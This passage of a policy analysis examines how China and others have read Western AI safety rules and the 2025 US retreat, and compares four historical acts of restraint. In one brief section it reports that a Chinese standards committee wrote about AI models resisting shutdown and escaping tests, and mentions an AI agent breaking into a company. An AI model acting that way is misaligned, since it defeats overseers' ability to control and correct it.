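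This reasoning works only for a rule that unconcerned leaders would want to drop. Such leaders would have reason to keep the Interim Measures, which help with censorship. A law that held back China's most powerful models could persuade outsiders that the country's current leaders were concerned, but probably only after the law had survived several years of competition with the United States.

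## How have China and others read Western rules and the US retreat?

Chinese officials and state media have mostly treated American calls for AI safety as a way to hold China back. Scholars and technology writers there have taken the danger more seriously. Regulators and lawyers have copied Western rules and institutions, which they can do without deciding whether Western concern about AI is sincere.

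### Safety as a way to preserve a lead

Chinese suspicion of American motives in AI predates the US safety proposals of 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, the Chinese academics Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong argued in an article that the United States was using its leadership in AI to maintain its hegemony. They feared a world of AI "haves and have-nots", and wanted China to counter American technology alliances through regional organisations of its own. Arcesati and Creemers discuss the article in *Chinese Assessments of AI* (2024), and Arcesati notes that such pessimism had become more common in China since Washington began restricting the country's access to chips.

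By 2026 the usual target was Anthropic, which warns about catastrophe and also wants to limit China's access to chips. On 14 May, while Trump was visiting Beijing, the company published a paper on how the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, attacked it twice. *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026) said that Anthropic was protecting its own profits. Three weeks later, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that the company had not argued for dialogue.

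Chinese state media had also dismissed a step that cost Anthropic money. In September 2025 the company barred Chinese-controlled businesses from its services, which one of its executives told the Financial Times would reduce revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars. The Chinese-language edition of Global Times called the move commercial hype in a headline. That was partly unfair, since publicity rarely costs so much. But the lost revenue shows only that Anthropic wanted to keep its models from Chinese companies, and it could have wanted that without fearing a catastrophe.

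The same argument followed Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing AI development. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about it by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He said these would disrupt global AI governance and that the ministry wanted all parties to work together. His reported answer addressed what Amodei had said about China, not whether companies should slow down. Global Times called the essay a plan for containment and did not mention Amodei's point that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation.

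Speaking to KPBS, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what it would look like for China to cooperate with Washington on the safety of frontier models while Washington denies it the computing power to build them.

The fullest statement of this suspicion came from Yuyuantantian, the account linked to Chinese state media that set conditions for talks with Washington. Its post of 30 August 2026 opened with Amodei's promise that AI could make the world "stunningly beautiful", then accused American companies of taking the technology in the wrong direction. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Yuyuantantian said the United States was trying to turn its own safety limits into default rules for the whole world. The account wanted both countries to decide together which dangers are real security threats and which are only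 technological competition.

That complaint is reasonable when a proposal combines safety duties with chip restrictions. It is much weaker against a law like California's SB 53, which mostly burdens American companies and takes nothing from China. If Washington wanted Beijing to treat US safety rules as evidence of concern, it could help to keep them separate from measures against China.

### Taking the warnings seriously

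Chinese readers have been much more receptive to Western arguments about AI than the attacks on Anthropic suggest. A fellow at GovAI, a British research centre, collected 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) presents the results.

| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources found | Likely total readership |
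|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | The United States should keep its lead through a vast state project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *AI 2027* | A scenario of a race between the United States and China | More than 20 | More than 1 million |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Amodei's account of the risks from powerful AI | More than 20 | More than 1 million |

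About 85 percent of the sources took no position on the essays, and most of the coverage summarised them faithfully. AI Era, a popular account on the messaging app WeChat, even described Amodei as "gentle and elegant". But only 43 percent mentioned competition between the United States and China, which is central to all four essays. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that named the Communist Party as a threat. The study suggests that individual writers and editors made most of these cuts, since the originals are freely available in China.

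Because of the cuts, many Chinese readers saw the argument that AI is dangerous but not the claims about the danger from China, so they may have found the authors more sincere than readers of the full text would. The study also inferred from the coverage that the Chinese state had no coherent line on such ideas. That inference was fair in May 2026, but it looks weaker after state outlets repeatedly attacked Anthropic's motives over the summer.

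These results concern essays by private citizens, and a reader persuaded by *AI 2027* might still think the White House does not share its writers' fears. A million readers is also a small audience in China, and the study did not measure whether any of them make policy.

Some Chinese experts closer to the government accept the danger too. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with reported links to the Ministry of State Security, published an essay during the week of Trump's visit in May. CICIR warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter by Concordia AI. It cited the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how fast AI was advancing.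 Four months later, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, did not include loss of control among the six risks he listed, so he may not share CICIR's view.

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, came closest to saying that Americans are sincere. In an article for Foreign Policy, which her centre republished in Chinese in September 2026, she wrote that China and the United States were starting to agree on the importance of AI safety. She based this on statements by the heads of leading laboratories, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. She had reason to be encouraging, because she was writing for an American magazine before official talks.

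### Rules worth copying

Chinese lawmakers have copied European technology law before. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 borrowed heavily from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, including its reach over companies abroad and its fines based on turnover. But China left its security agencies far freer to collect data than a European reader might expect. Beijing evidently found parts of the European law useful, and it could adopt them without sharing Europe's reasons for passing it.

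AI law could develop in a similar way. In 2023 a team led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted a model AI law that would require companies to get permits for products on a list of the riskiest kinds. This resembles the EU's practice of reserving its strictest duties for risky uses, though Beijing has long used such lists to control foreign investment. The draft was an academic proposal with no legal force.

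According to AI Frontiers, which draws on Matt Sheehan's research, foreign ideas reach Chinese regulators through academics, journalists and company researchers, who study debates abroad and bring what they learn into the drafting of Chinese rules. On this account, a Western law can influence China even if no Chinese leader reads it or respects the lawmakers who wrote it.

Institutions can spread in the same way. The Western safety institutes gave the Chinese government a reason to create a body that could meet them, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer and colleagues note that the association deals with the institutes directly, outside the United Nations, where China has traditionally preferred to discuss AI governance. Because the association is a network, the government also did not have to choose one Chinese organisation over the others.

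### The federal retreat of 2025

The US federal government never had much binding AI safety law to repeal. The closest thing was an executive order that Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, while China signed it. In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes, the White House published its AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" on the cover.

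The retreat was less complete than these events suggest. The renamed centre kept testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the Action Plan supported research on controlling AI. Washington dropped the duty on companies and most of its safety language. Foreign observers could therefore conclude that the new administration disliked regulation, but they should have been more cautious about concluding that it was not worried about AI's dangers.

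Beijing's immediate response to Vance concerned his remarks about China, in which he had warned other countries against partnerships with "authoritarian regimes". According to Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu* (2025), a foreign ministry spokesman replied that China attached great importance to AI safety and opposed drawing lines based on ideology. The reply let China present itself as the more responsible power without promising any new rules.

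Chinese scholars took longer to reach their judgements. In *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, Lu and Cai (2025) described American policy as putting innovation first and keeping regulation to a minimum. They called one of its features "de-ethicisation", meaning that ethics had dropped out of it, but saw considerable room for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, technical standards and the spread of intelligent weapons. In *从技术到权力* (2026), Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo of Fudan University cite another scholar's textual analysis, which found that American strategy had become more confrontational while ideas about governance faded. Xiao likewise wrote in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (May 2026) that Washington had moved from governing innovation towards strategic competition.

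None of these authors treats the US retreat as a reason for China to drop its rules. China kept its binding measures, and in September 2025 TC260 added stronger language on loss of control to its guidance. Beijing had been easing its treatment of AI companies since ChatGPT appeared, two years before Trump returned to office, so the US retreat is a poor explanation for that easing.

The timing of Chinese diplomacy can also make it look like a response to Washington when it was planned earlier. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai three days after the Action Plan came out, but the conference takes place every year and Chinese officials must have prepared the proposal earlier. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns against superintelligence, traces such Chinese offers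 back to at least 2017.

### Brussels and London after the retreat

European leaders in Paris rejected part of Vance's message and accepted part of it. At the same summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules for the whole EU but also promised to cut red tape. That week the Commission dropped a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the Financial Times that the aim was to make Europe more competitive and denied that the Commission was giving in to American pressure.

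In July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in the AI Act, but in November the Commission proposed pausing its rules for high-risk AI. The official reason was that technical standards were late. American pressure may have contributed, but the EU also had its own motive, since Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness had criticised the burden of EU technology rules in September 2024, before Trump's election. The EU did not simply follow Washington, because it kept the Act's duties on systemic risk, the part that most affected American frontier developers.

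Britain moved faster, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after Vance's speech. It said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons and crime, not on bias or free speech. Later that month, sources in the governing Labour Party told the Guardian that ministers had delayed a promised bill on the most powerful models because they wanted to align with the Trump administration.

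This is some of the most direct evidence that the American retreat changed another country's plans, but it comes from unnamed politicians, who may have had their own reasons to blame Washington for a bill that was unfinished anyway. It also suggests that British ministers delayed the bill because they wanted good relations with Trump, which they could have done without becoming any less worried about AI or learning anything about how worried he was.

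### The turn after Mythos

Washington's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the AI talks with China, but found it uninterested. He said in May that this had "all changed in the past few weeks". Administration officials told the newspaper that alarm about Mythos in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said almost no American policymakers wanted formal talks with China on AI governance.

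When Trump visited Beijing that month, he and Xi agreed to start an official AI dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state groups. The United States could want that purely to stop hackers and terrorists, so this goal was only slight evidence that Washington feared losing control of AI.

Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a day after Amodei published an earlier essay on AI policy. The order was the most forceful federal action of the year. Anthropic had no practical way to check each user's nationality, so it took both models offline everywhere, according to Wang and Zhang's *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (2026).

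The order hurt a leading American company far more than SB 53 does. But it applied only to foreigners, and a model that escapes human control is dangerous whatever its user's nationality. A government worried about spies, hackers or lost technology would have had good reason to issue such an order. Wang and Zhang, writing in China Daily, compared it to Cold War tactics. A Chinese analyst could accept that the White House now considered the models dangerous and still conclude that it was mainly worried about China getting them.

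Trump's public statements remained hostile to regulation. On the day Guo answered questions about Amodei's essay, Trump described calls for his government to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could help China overtake the United States. Two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed the voluntary White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

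A month earlier, Yuyuantantian had demanded proof that American companies face the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. The accord partly meets that demand. It includes an auditor, but nobody can enforce it in court, and a company can leave at any time.

An accord like this might do little to reverse the retreat's effect on how concerned the US president appears. Suppose a Chinese analyst began 2025 thinking there was a 0.30 chance that Trump was concerned about catastrophic risk. If a concerned president would have made that year's retreat with probability 0.3 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.7, the analyst's estimate falls to about 0.16. If a concerned president would then sign a voluntary accord with probability 0.8 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.6, the estimate rises only to about 0.20.

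This assumes that Trump's beliefs stayed the same. If Mythos changed his mind, the retreat is evidence of a view he no longer holds, and the analyst should give it less weight. Officials' accounts to the Los Angeles Times make it plausible that views within the administration changed somewhat, though alarm about a cyberweapon is not quite the same as alarm about losing control of AI.

### How Beijing and others answered the turn

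Chinese experts welcomed the new dialogue in May but wanted it narrow. According to the Concordia AI newsletter, Xiao called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposed exchanges on testing, joint exercises and ways to report incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggested extending the US-China statement on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia. Cai Cuihong wanted both sides to share incident reports and testing methods, but she warned that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks the United States defined alone. She also objected to using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange.

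Officials also kept talking. At the White House in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold what the American side called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Guo called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for AI governance (Yeni Şafak, 2026, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Bessent said future talks could cover AI agents nobody can control, which was closer to catastrophic risk than what he described in May.

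Beijing agreed to this dialogue a few days before the White House accord and without any new US federal law on AI safety. Yuyuantantian had insisted on equal rules for American companies before any substantive talks. So either that condition was partly a bargaining position, or Beijing did not yet regard the agreed dialogue as substantive. The second remains possible because an emergency mechanism Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed in September was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

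By then the messages were mixed again. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. Three days later in Shenzhen, Xi asked Trump for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In a speech at the same summit, Trump rejected global AI rules. He could still favour domestic rules or a private deal with Xi, so the speech was weaker evidence of indifference than it sounded.

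American allies responded to the US retreat partly by joining Washington's security measures. In November, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and five other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, and to protect ports, energy and computer networks. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groups. The signatories may also fear a catastrophe, but a country that only wanted reliable chips and good relations with Washington would have signed too.

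### What changed rules, and what only drew comment

The evidence of influence is better for some changes than for others.

| Change | Possible foreign influence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China's AI safety association (2025) | Western AI safety institutes | Strong: it calls itself their counterpart and was set up to deal with them |
| Chinese companies' safety commitments (2024) | The Seoul commitments | Fairly strong: the texts are very similar, and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, had signed in Seoul |
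| TC260's framework 3.0 (2026) | Tests and incidents involving advanced models | Strong: the committee cites industry reports of them |
| China's draft export controls (2026) | Biden's export rule of January 2025 | Moderate: the threshold is the same, and the ministry says it studied international practice |
| Britain's delayed AI bill (2025) | The US retreat | Moderate: unnamed Labour sources |
| EU delay to high-risk duties (2026) | The US retreat | Weak: American pressure and timing, but the EU gave other reasons |

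American models and accidents seem to have influenced Chinese policy documents at least as much as American rules have. TC260 wrote about models that resist shutdown and escape from tests, and Chen named Mythos when he described the danger of cyberattacks. Neither had to believe that Washington was worried in order to raise these dangers. A report that an AI agent broke into a real company can alarm an official who dismisses the American president's speech about it.

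The entries in the table show governments copying useful ideas, seeking a place in talks or trying to please a powerful partner. None shows a government changing a rule because it concluded that another government sincerely feared a catastrophe.

### What leaders conclude in private

Very little is known about how Xi and his closest colleagues view Western AI rules or the US retreat. The Los Angeles Times reports that when Xi met Biden near San Francisco in November 2023, he and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI. Six months later in Geneva, their delegation dismissed American worries. The two accounts suggest different attitudes, and both rest on American or American-allied impressions of what Chinese officials meant.

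Bloomberg's reporting gets slightly closer to private opinion. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Chinese officials feared someone might use Mythos against China, and questioned why Anthropic denied them access for normal purposes. These officials seem to have believed the model was dangerous, but their reported fear was of an American weapon, and it doesn't show whether they thought Washington feared the model too.

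Public commentary can't establish how Chinese officials reacted to Western rules. Bloomberg describes Yuyuantantian as an account that often signals official thinking, but its August post also served to strengthen China's position before a summit. Scholars at Fudan and Tsinghua may advise the government without knowing what it decides. Evidence is also limited across the Pacific and in Europe, where ministers rarely say publicly that they changed a law because of their beliefs about Trump. Historians may eventually find in the archives that SB 53 or the White House accord impressed someone in Beijing, but so far the people who would know have not said so.

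## Has restraint at home convinced rivals before?

Governments have limited themselves before and wanted others to follow. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, banned most spray cans containing CFCs in 1978 and renounced one kind of anti-satellite test in 2022. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1985. These four cases are too few to show how often restraint persuades others, but they show several ways it can fail.

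### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American offensive biological weapons programme. He told reporters that his decisions would "sharply reduce the chance" of any nation using chemical or biological weapons. Between 1970 and 1972 the United States destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign journalists, but it continued defensive research.

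The renunciation was a small sacrifice. American officials thought the weapons had little military use, and the country still had its nuclear arsenal. A government with no goodwill towards Moscow might have made the same decision.

Soviet officials did not seem impressed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) describes how four of them, led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons facilities in August 1972 that the United States was turning into cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, so the building they saw looked much as the army had left it, and Petrovsky complained about the "superficiality" of the visit.

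The KGB, the Soviet security service, told the country's weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing and that they had to match it. Some of the scientists found these briefings crude. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known the truth from raw reports but did not necessarily pass it on. Instead, a story circulated that Washington had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies.

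Petrovsky's visit also came too late to matter. The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Four months later the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

The Soviet leadership might have gone ahead with its biological weapons programme even if it had believed Nixon. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for Soviet genetics, which had fallen far behind the West. He reportedly said that the Party would pay for one weapon but not for ten medicines. The military wanted any new technology that the Americans might have, and generals could imagine using the weapons against the United States or China. Distrust of Nixon made the programme easier to justify, because Ovchinnikov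 could argue that the Pentagon would probably use genetic engineering to make new pathogens.

American openness may have added to the distrust. In 1970 a US Army journal published "Ethnic Weapons", an article about agents that would harm only certain races. A Soviet military journal would almost never have printed such an article without official approval, and Zilinskas suggests that Soviet officers assumed the same of American journals.

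The US government may also have undermined the evidence of its own restraint. After 1969, American intelligence spread false stories that the country was still secretly making biological weapons, according to a history by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas described in *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). Leitenberg and Zilinskas think this deception may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

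A hypothetical example shows how much damage such a story can do. Suppose a Soviet analyst puts the probability that the American programme has ended at 0.5. The analyst thinks Washington would publicly destroy its stocks with probability 0.95 if it had ended the programme, and 0.5 if it wanted to hide one. Seeing the destruction raises the analyst's estimate that the programme has ended to about 0.66. A trusted spy then reports a secret programme. If the analyst expects such a report with probability 0.05 when there is no programme and 0.5 when there is one, the estimate falls to about 0.16.

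The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without provisions for routine inspections. The Soviet Union violated the convention until it collapsed, using five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. An anthrax leak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people in 1979. Western governments learned the full size of the programme only from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992. Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons helped produce a treaty that most countries joined, but it did not restrain the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States.

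### CFCs in spray cans, 1978

In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Three American agencies banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in March 1978. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) notes that companies could still use CFCs in sprays as solvents and active ingredients. The ban also did not cover refrigeration or foam.

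The ozone case is the only one of the four that mainly tested whether a government believed in a shared danger. Ozone loss would harm Europeans as much as Americans. European officials had to judge whether the United States really thought the gases were dangerous and whether it was right, but they didn't have to consider whether it might attack.

The ban was only moderate evidence of that belief, because substitutes already existed. SC Johnson, a maker of household products, says it removed CFC propellants from all its production lines in June 1975. American consumers were also worried about sprays, so politicians had a reason to act even if they doubted the science.

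A few countries took similar steps. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reported that Sweden would start phasing out the sprays in 1979, that Canada had arranged a voluntary reduction and that the Netherlands required labels. But most European countries and Japan were more cautious, according to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*. In 1980 the European Community agreed to cut CFC use in sprays by 30 percent and to stop adding production capacity. These measures were much weaker than the American ban.

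When negotiations on a treaty began in the 1980s, the United States and its allies proposed a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, and the Europeans proposed a worldwide cap on production capacity. Each side had already adopted the rule it proposed, so neither would have had to give up anything new. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that European industrialists suspected American companies had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty so they could sell them. The Chinese account Yuyuantantian made a similar complaint about AI, accusing Washington of turning its own safety limits into default rules for everyone.

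The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their production and imports of certain CFCs by 1998. Diplomats credited a new environmental awareness, while companies said they had simply followed the science. The 1985 discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica had alarmed governments, but conclusive evidence that CFCs caused it came only after the signing.

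Self-interest also helped. American producers had lost much of their spray-can market while their European competitors kept theirs, so a treaty that also bound the Europeans appealed to them. DuPont, the world's largest producer, supported some international limits from 1986 but did not accept the case for deep cuts. Greenpeace (1997) quotes a March 1988 letter in which the company's chairman told US senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

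The American ban therefore probably contributed to the treaty more by changing what American companies wanted than by convincing Europeans that the United States was sincere. The treaty came nine years after the ban, and by then new measurements of the atmosphere had given Europeans a reason to act that did not depend on trusting the United States.

### Nuclear tests, 1985–87

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that he promised to wait until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States joined in. He extended the moratorium several times, eventually to 1 January 1987. The United States kept testing throughout, and Soviet tests resumed in February 1987.

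This was a larger sacrifice than Nixon's. In a speech reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986), Gorbachev said that nobody can upgrade nuclear weapons without tests. The Soviet Union stopped testing for more than 18 months while the United States continued. American officials replied that the Soviet Union had hurried through a series of tests beforehand. That would have made the first few months less of a sacrifice, but the objection is weaker for a moratorium that lasted into a second year.

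Time reported that the Reagan administration treated the offer as a propaganda ploy. A year later, in an analysis dated 20 August 1986, the US government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS, 1986) likewise judged that Gorbachev's latest extension was aimed primarily at Western critics of Reagan's refusal to stop testing.

Moscow did use its test moratorium for propaganda. Time's *Disarming Tiff* described how Moscow gained a public relations advantage from Washington's quick refusal in August 1985 and tried to increase it by inviting international experts to inspect two civilian reactors. But a leader can want both good publicity and fewer tests. The State Department's spokesman also said that a moratorium was "not in our security interests", an objection that would have applied even if every American official had believed Gorbachev was sincere.

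Gorbachev's offer of inspections got more attention than the Soviet testing moratorium itself. On 5 December 1985 he wrote to Reagan that if the United States stopped testing too, American inspectors could visit the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating. Time reported that the administration suddenly began listening, because Soviet leaders had refused such visits for 25 years. In July 1986 scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site.

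Historians disagree about how much all this contributed to trust. The argument that the moratorium helped is that it was part of a wider campaign that Reagan responded to. In January 1986 Gorbachev extended the moratorium and proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials dismissed the proposal as pure propaganda, but the National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents, found that Reagan welcomed it and that it helped lead to the Reykjavik summit that October. Reagan's response fits Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders rely heavily on personal impressions, since he had met Gorbachev two months before the proposal.

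The Reykjavik summit failed 14 months into the moratorium, which is evidence against the idea that restraint convinces rivals. According to the National Security Archive (2006), a deal there would have needed "an exceptional level of trust" that the two sides had not yet developed, so any trust the moratorium had built was not enough.

The breakthrough came in December 1987 with the INF Treaty, which eliminated the two countries' intermediate-range missiles. The Soviets had resumed testing ten months earlier. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, describe the treaty as all the Soviets could salvage from their abolition proposal. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) emphasises the treaty's new methods of verification and notes that Soviet negotiators had suggested even more intrusive inspections. Kydd's work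 on reassurance gives most of the credit to this treaty and to later concessions, such as the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the cuts in Soviet troops.

The moratorium may still have helped Gorbachev's later offers look consistent. A larger effect is hard to argue for, because he made so many concessions in so few years that nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them.

### Anti-satellite tests, 2022

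On 18 April 2022 the United States became the first country to promise not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the Earth's surface. Such tests leave debris in orbit for years or decades, and no international law prohibits them (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). China's test in January 2007 produced more than 3,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and over 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. Russia had carried out a similar test five months before the American promise.

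The United States gave up very little by making the pledge. According to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022), it formalised what had been implicit American policy since 2008. The Pentagon strongly supported it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that these tests achieve little. The pledge also did not restrict other ways of attacking satellites, as Payload notes. The United States depends heavily on satellites, so it would have wanted less debris even if it had no interest in reassuring anyone.

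By October 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, according to Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Antisatellite Missile Tests*. The UN General Assembly had supported the moratorium on 7 December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained, SpaceNews (2023) reported. Those three and the United States are the only countries that have ever demonstrated the weapon, so the countries that followed the United States had never conducted the tests they promised to forgo.

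The votes don't show that Moscow and Beijing thought the Americans were lying. Both governments had already disagreed with Washington over which weapons to restrict. Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* notes that the United States had opposed a Russian and Chinese draft treaty on space weapons without offering an alternative. Russian and Chinese officials could have believed the pledge and still objected that it restricted a weapon the United States no longer needed to test.

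### What made a difference

The table compares the four cases. The entries on cost and suspicion are rough judgements.

| Case | Visibility | Cost to the sender | Could a rival check? | Rival's earlier suspicion | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | High for the destruction of stocks, low for any secret work | Low | Barely | Very high | Secretly expanded its own programme |
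| CFC sprays, 1978 | High | Low to moderate | Easily, by looking at products on sale | Moderate, and mostly about trade | Adopted weak limits in 1980 and signed a treaty in 1987 |
| Nuclear tests, 1985–87 | High | Fairly high | Fairly well, with seismic instruments | High | Kept testing, but later signed a treaty on missiles |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | High | Low | Easily, by tracking debris | High | Voted against the moratorium |

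Rivals noticed all four acts of restraint, so visibility doesn't explain the differences, and neither does the size of the sacrifice. Gorbachev gave up the most and met an immediate refusal, while the CFC ban, which required fairly little sacrifice, preceded the most successful treaty. Gorbachev's restraint may still have changed some minds in Washington, but the administration had its own reasons to keep testing.

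Verification helped when the dispute was about whether a rival was being honest. Gorbachev's offer of inspectors interested officials who had ignored his moratorium, and inspections let the two sides agree the INF Treaty with less trust than the Reykjavik proposals would have required. Petrovsky's tour of the American laboratories achieved nothing comparable, partly because a visitor to a few buildings can't rule out secret work elsewhere. In the anti-satellite case, checking was easy but made no difference to Russia or China, which objected to the choice of weapons to restrict.

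Earlier suspicion mattered most where the rival could explain the restraint away. A Soviet official who expected deception could treat the destruction of American weapons stocks as part of the deception. European suspicion about CFCs was narrower, and independent science could overcome it, because the ozone hole over Antarctica was evidence of a problem even to Europeans who thought DuPont was greedy.

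### Where AI rules fit

Today's AI safety laws are closest to the anti-satellite pledge in how little they require countries to give up. SB 53 largely turned existing company practice into law, much as the American pledge formalised existing policy. The EU's rules bind few European developers, so they are weak evidence of concern for the same reason as the pledges of countries that had never shot down a satellite.

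The biological weapons case is the most worrying precedent for activities the laws don't cover. A Chinese analyst who sees California regulate OpenAI can still suspect that dangerous work continues in a classified laboratory, just as Soviet officials suspected that American weapons research had moved to universities. Military exemptions make this suspicion more plausible, as would any attempt by American or Chinese intelligence to deceive the other side about a secret AI programme. Nixon's case also shows that a government can give up a weapon it considers useless just before new technology makes that weapon more attractive.

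Like the CFC ban, AI safety rules apply to commercial products that foreigners can often buy and examine, and they concern a danger that could reach every country. Chinese laboratories can test models for dangerous behaviour without first deciding whether Americans are sincere, just as European scientists could measure ozone.

The comparison with CFCs is less encouraging in other respects. Companies could replace the CFCs in a spray can with another gas, but frontier AI models have no equally capable substitute that is free of catastrophic risk. Giving up CFC sprays also didn't make a country weaker than its rivals. The hole in the ozone layer was a measurable warning that came before most of the harm, while a sceptic can see an escaped AI agent as an ordinary software failure.

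No AI law so far resembles Gorbachev's moratorium, because none makes developers stop training while foreign rivals continue. None invites a rival's inspectors either. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but Chinese officials would have to trust the auditors as well as the companies. Letting foreign experts repeat some of those audits would come closer to the offer that made Reagan's officials start listening.

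## Can rules that prove little still help cooperation?

An AI safety rule that is easy for a government to adopt reveals little about what that government fears, but it can still make cooperation easier. It can give negotiators an obvious limit to agree on, start a practice that other countries copy, or create offices and procedures that an agreement would need anyway. A government can benefit in all of these ways without knowing whether its rival is worried about catastrophe.

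### Focal points and cheap talk

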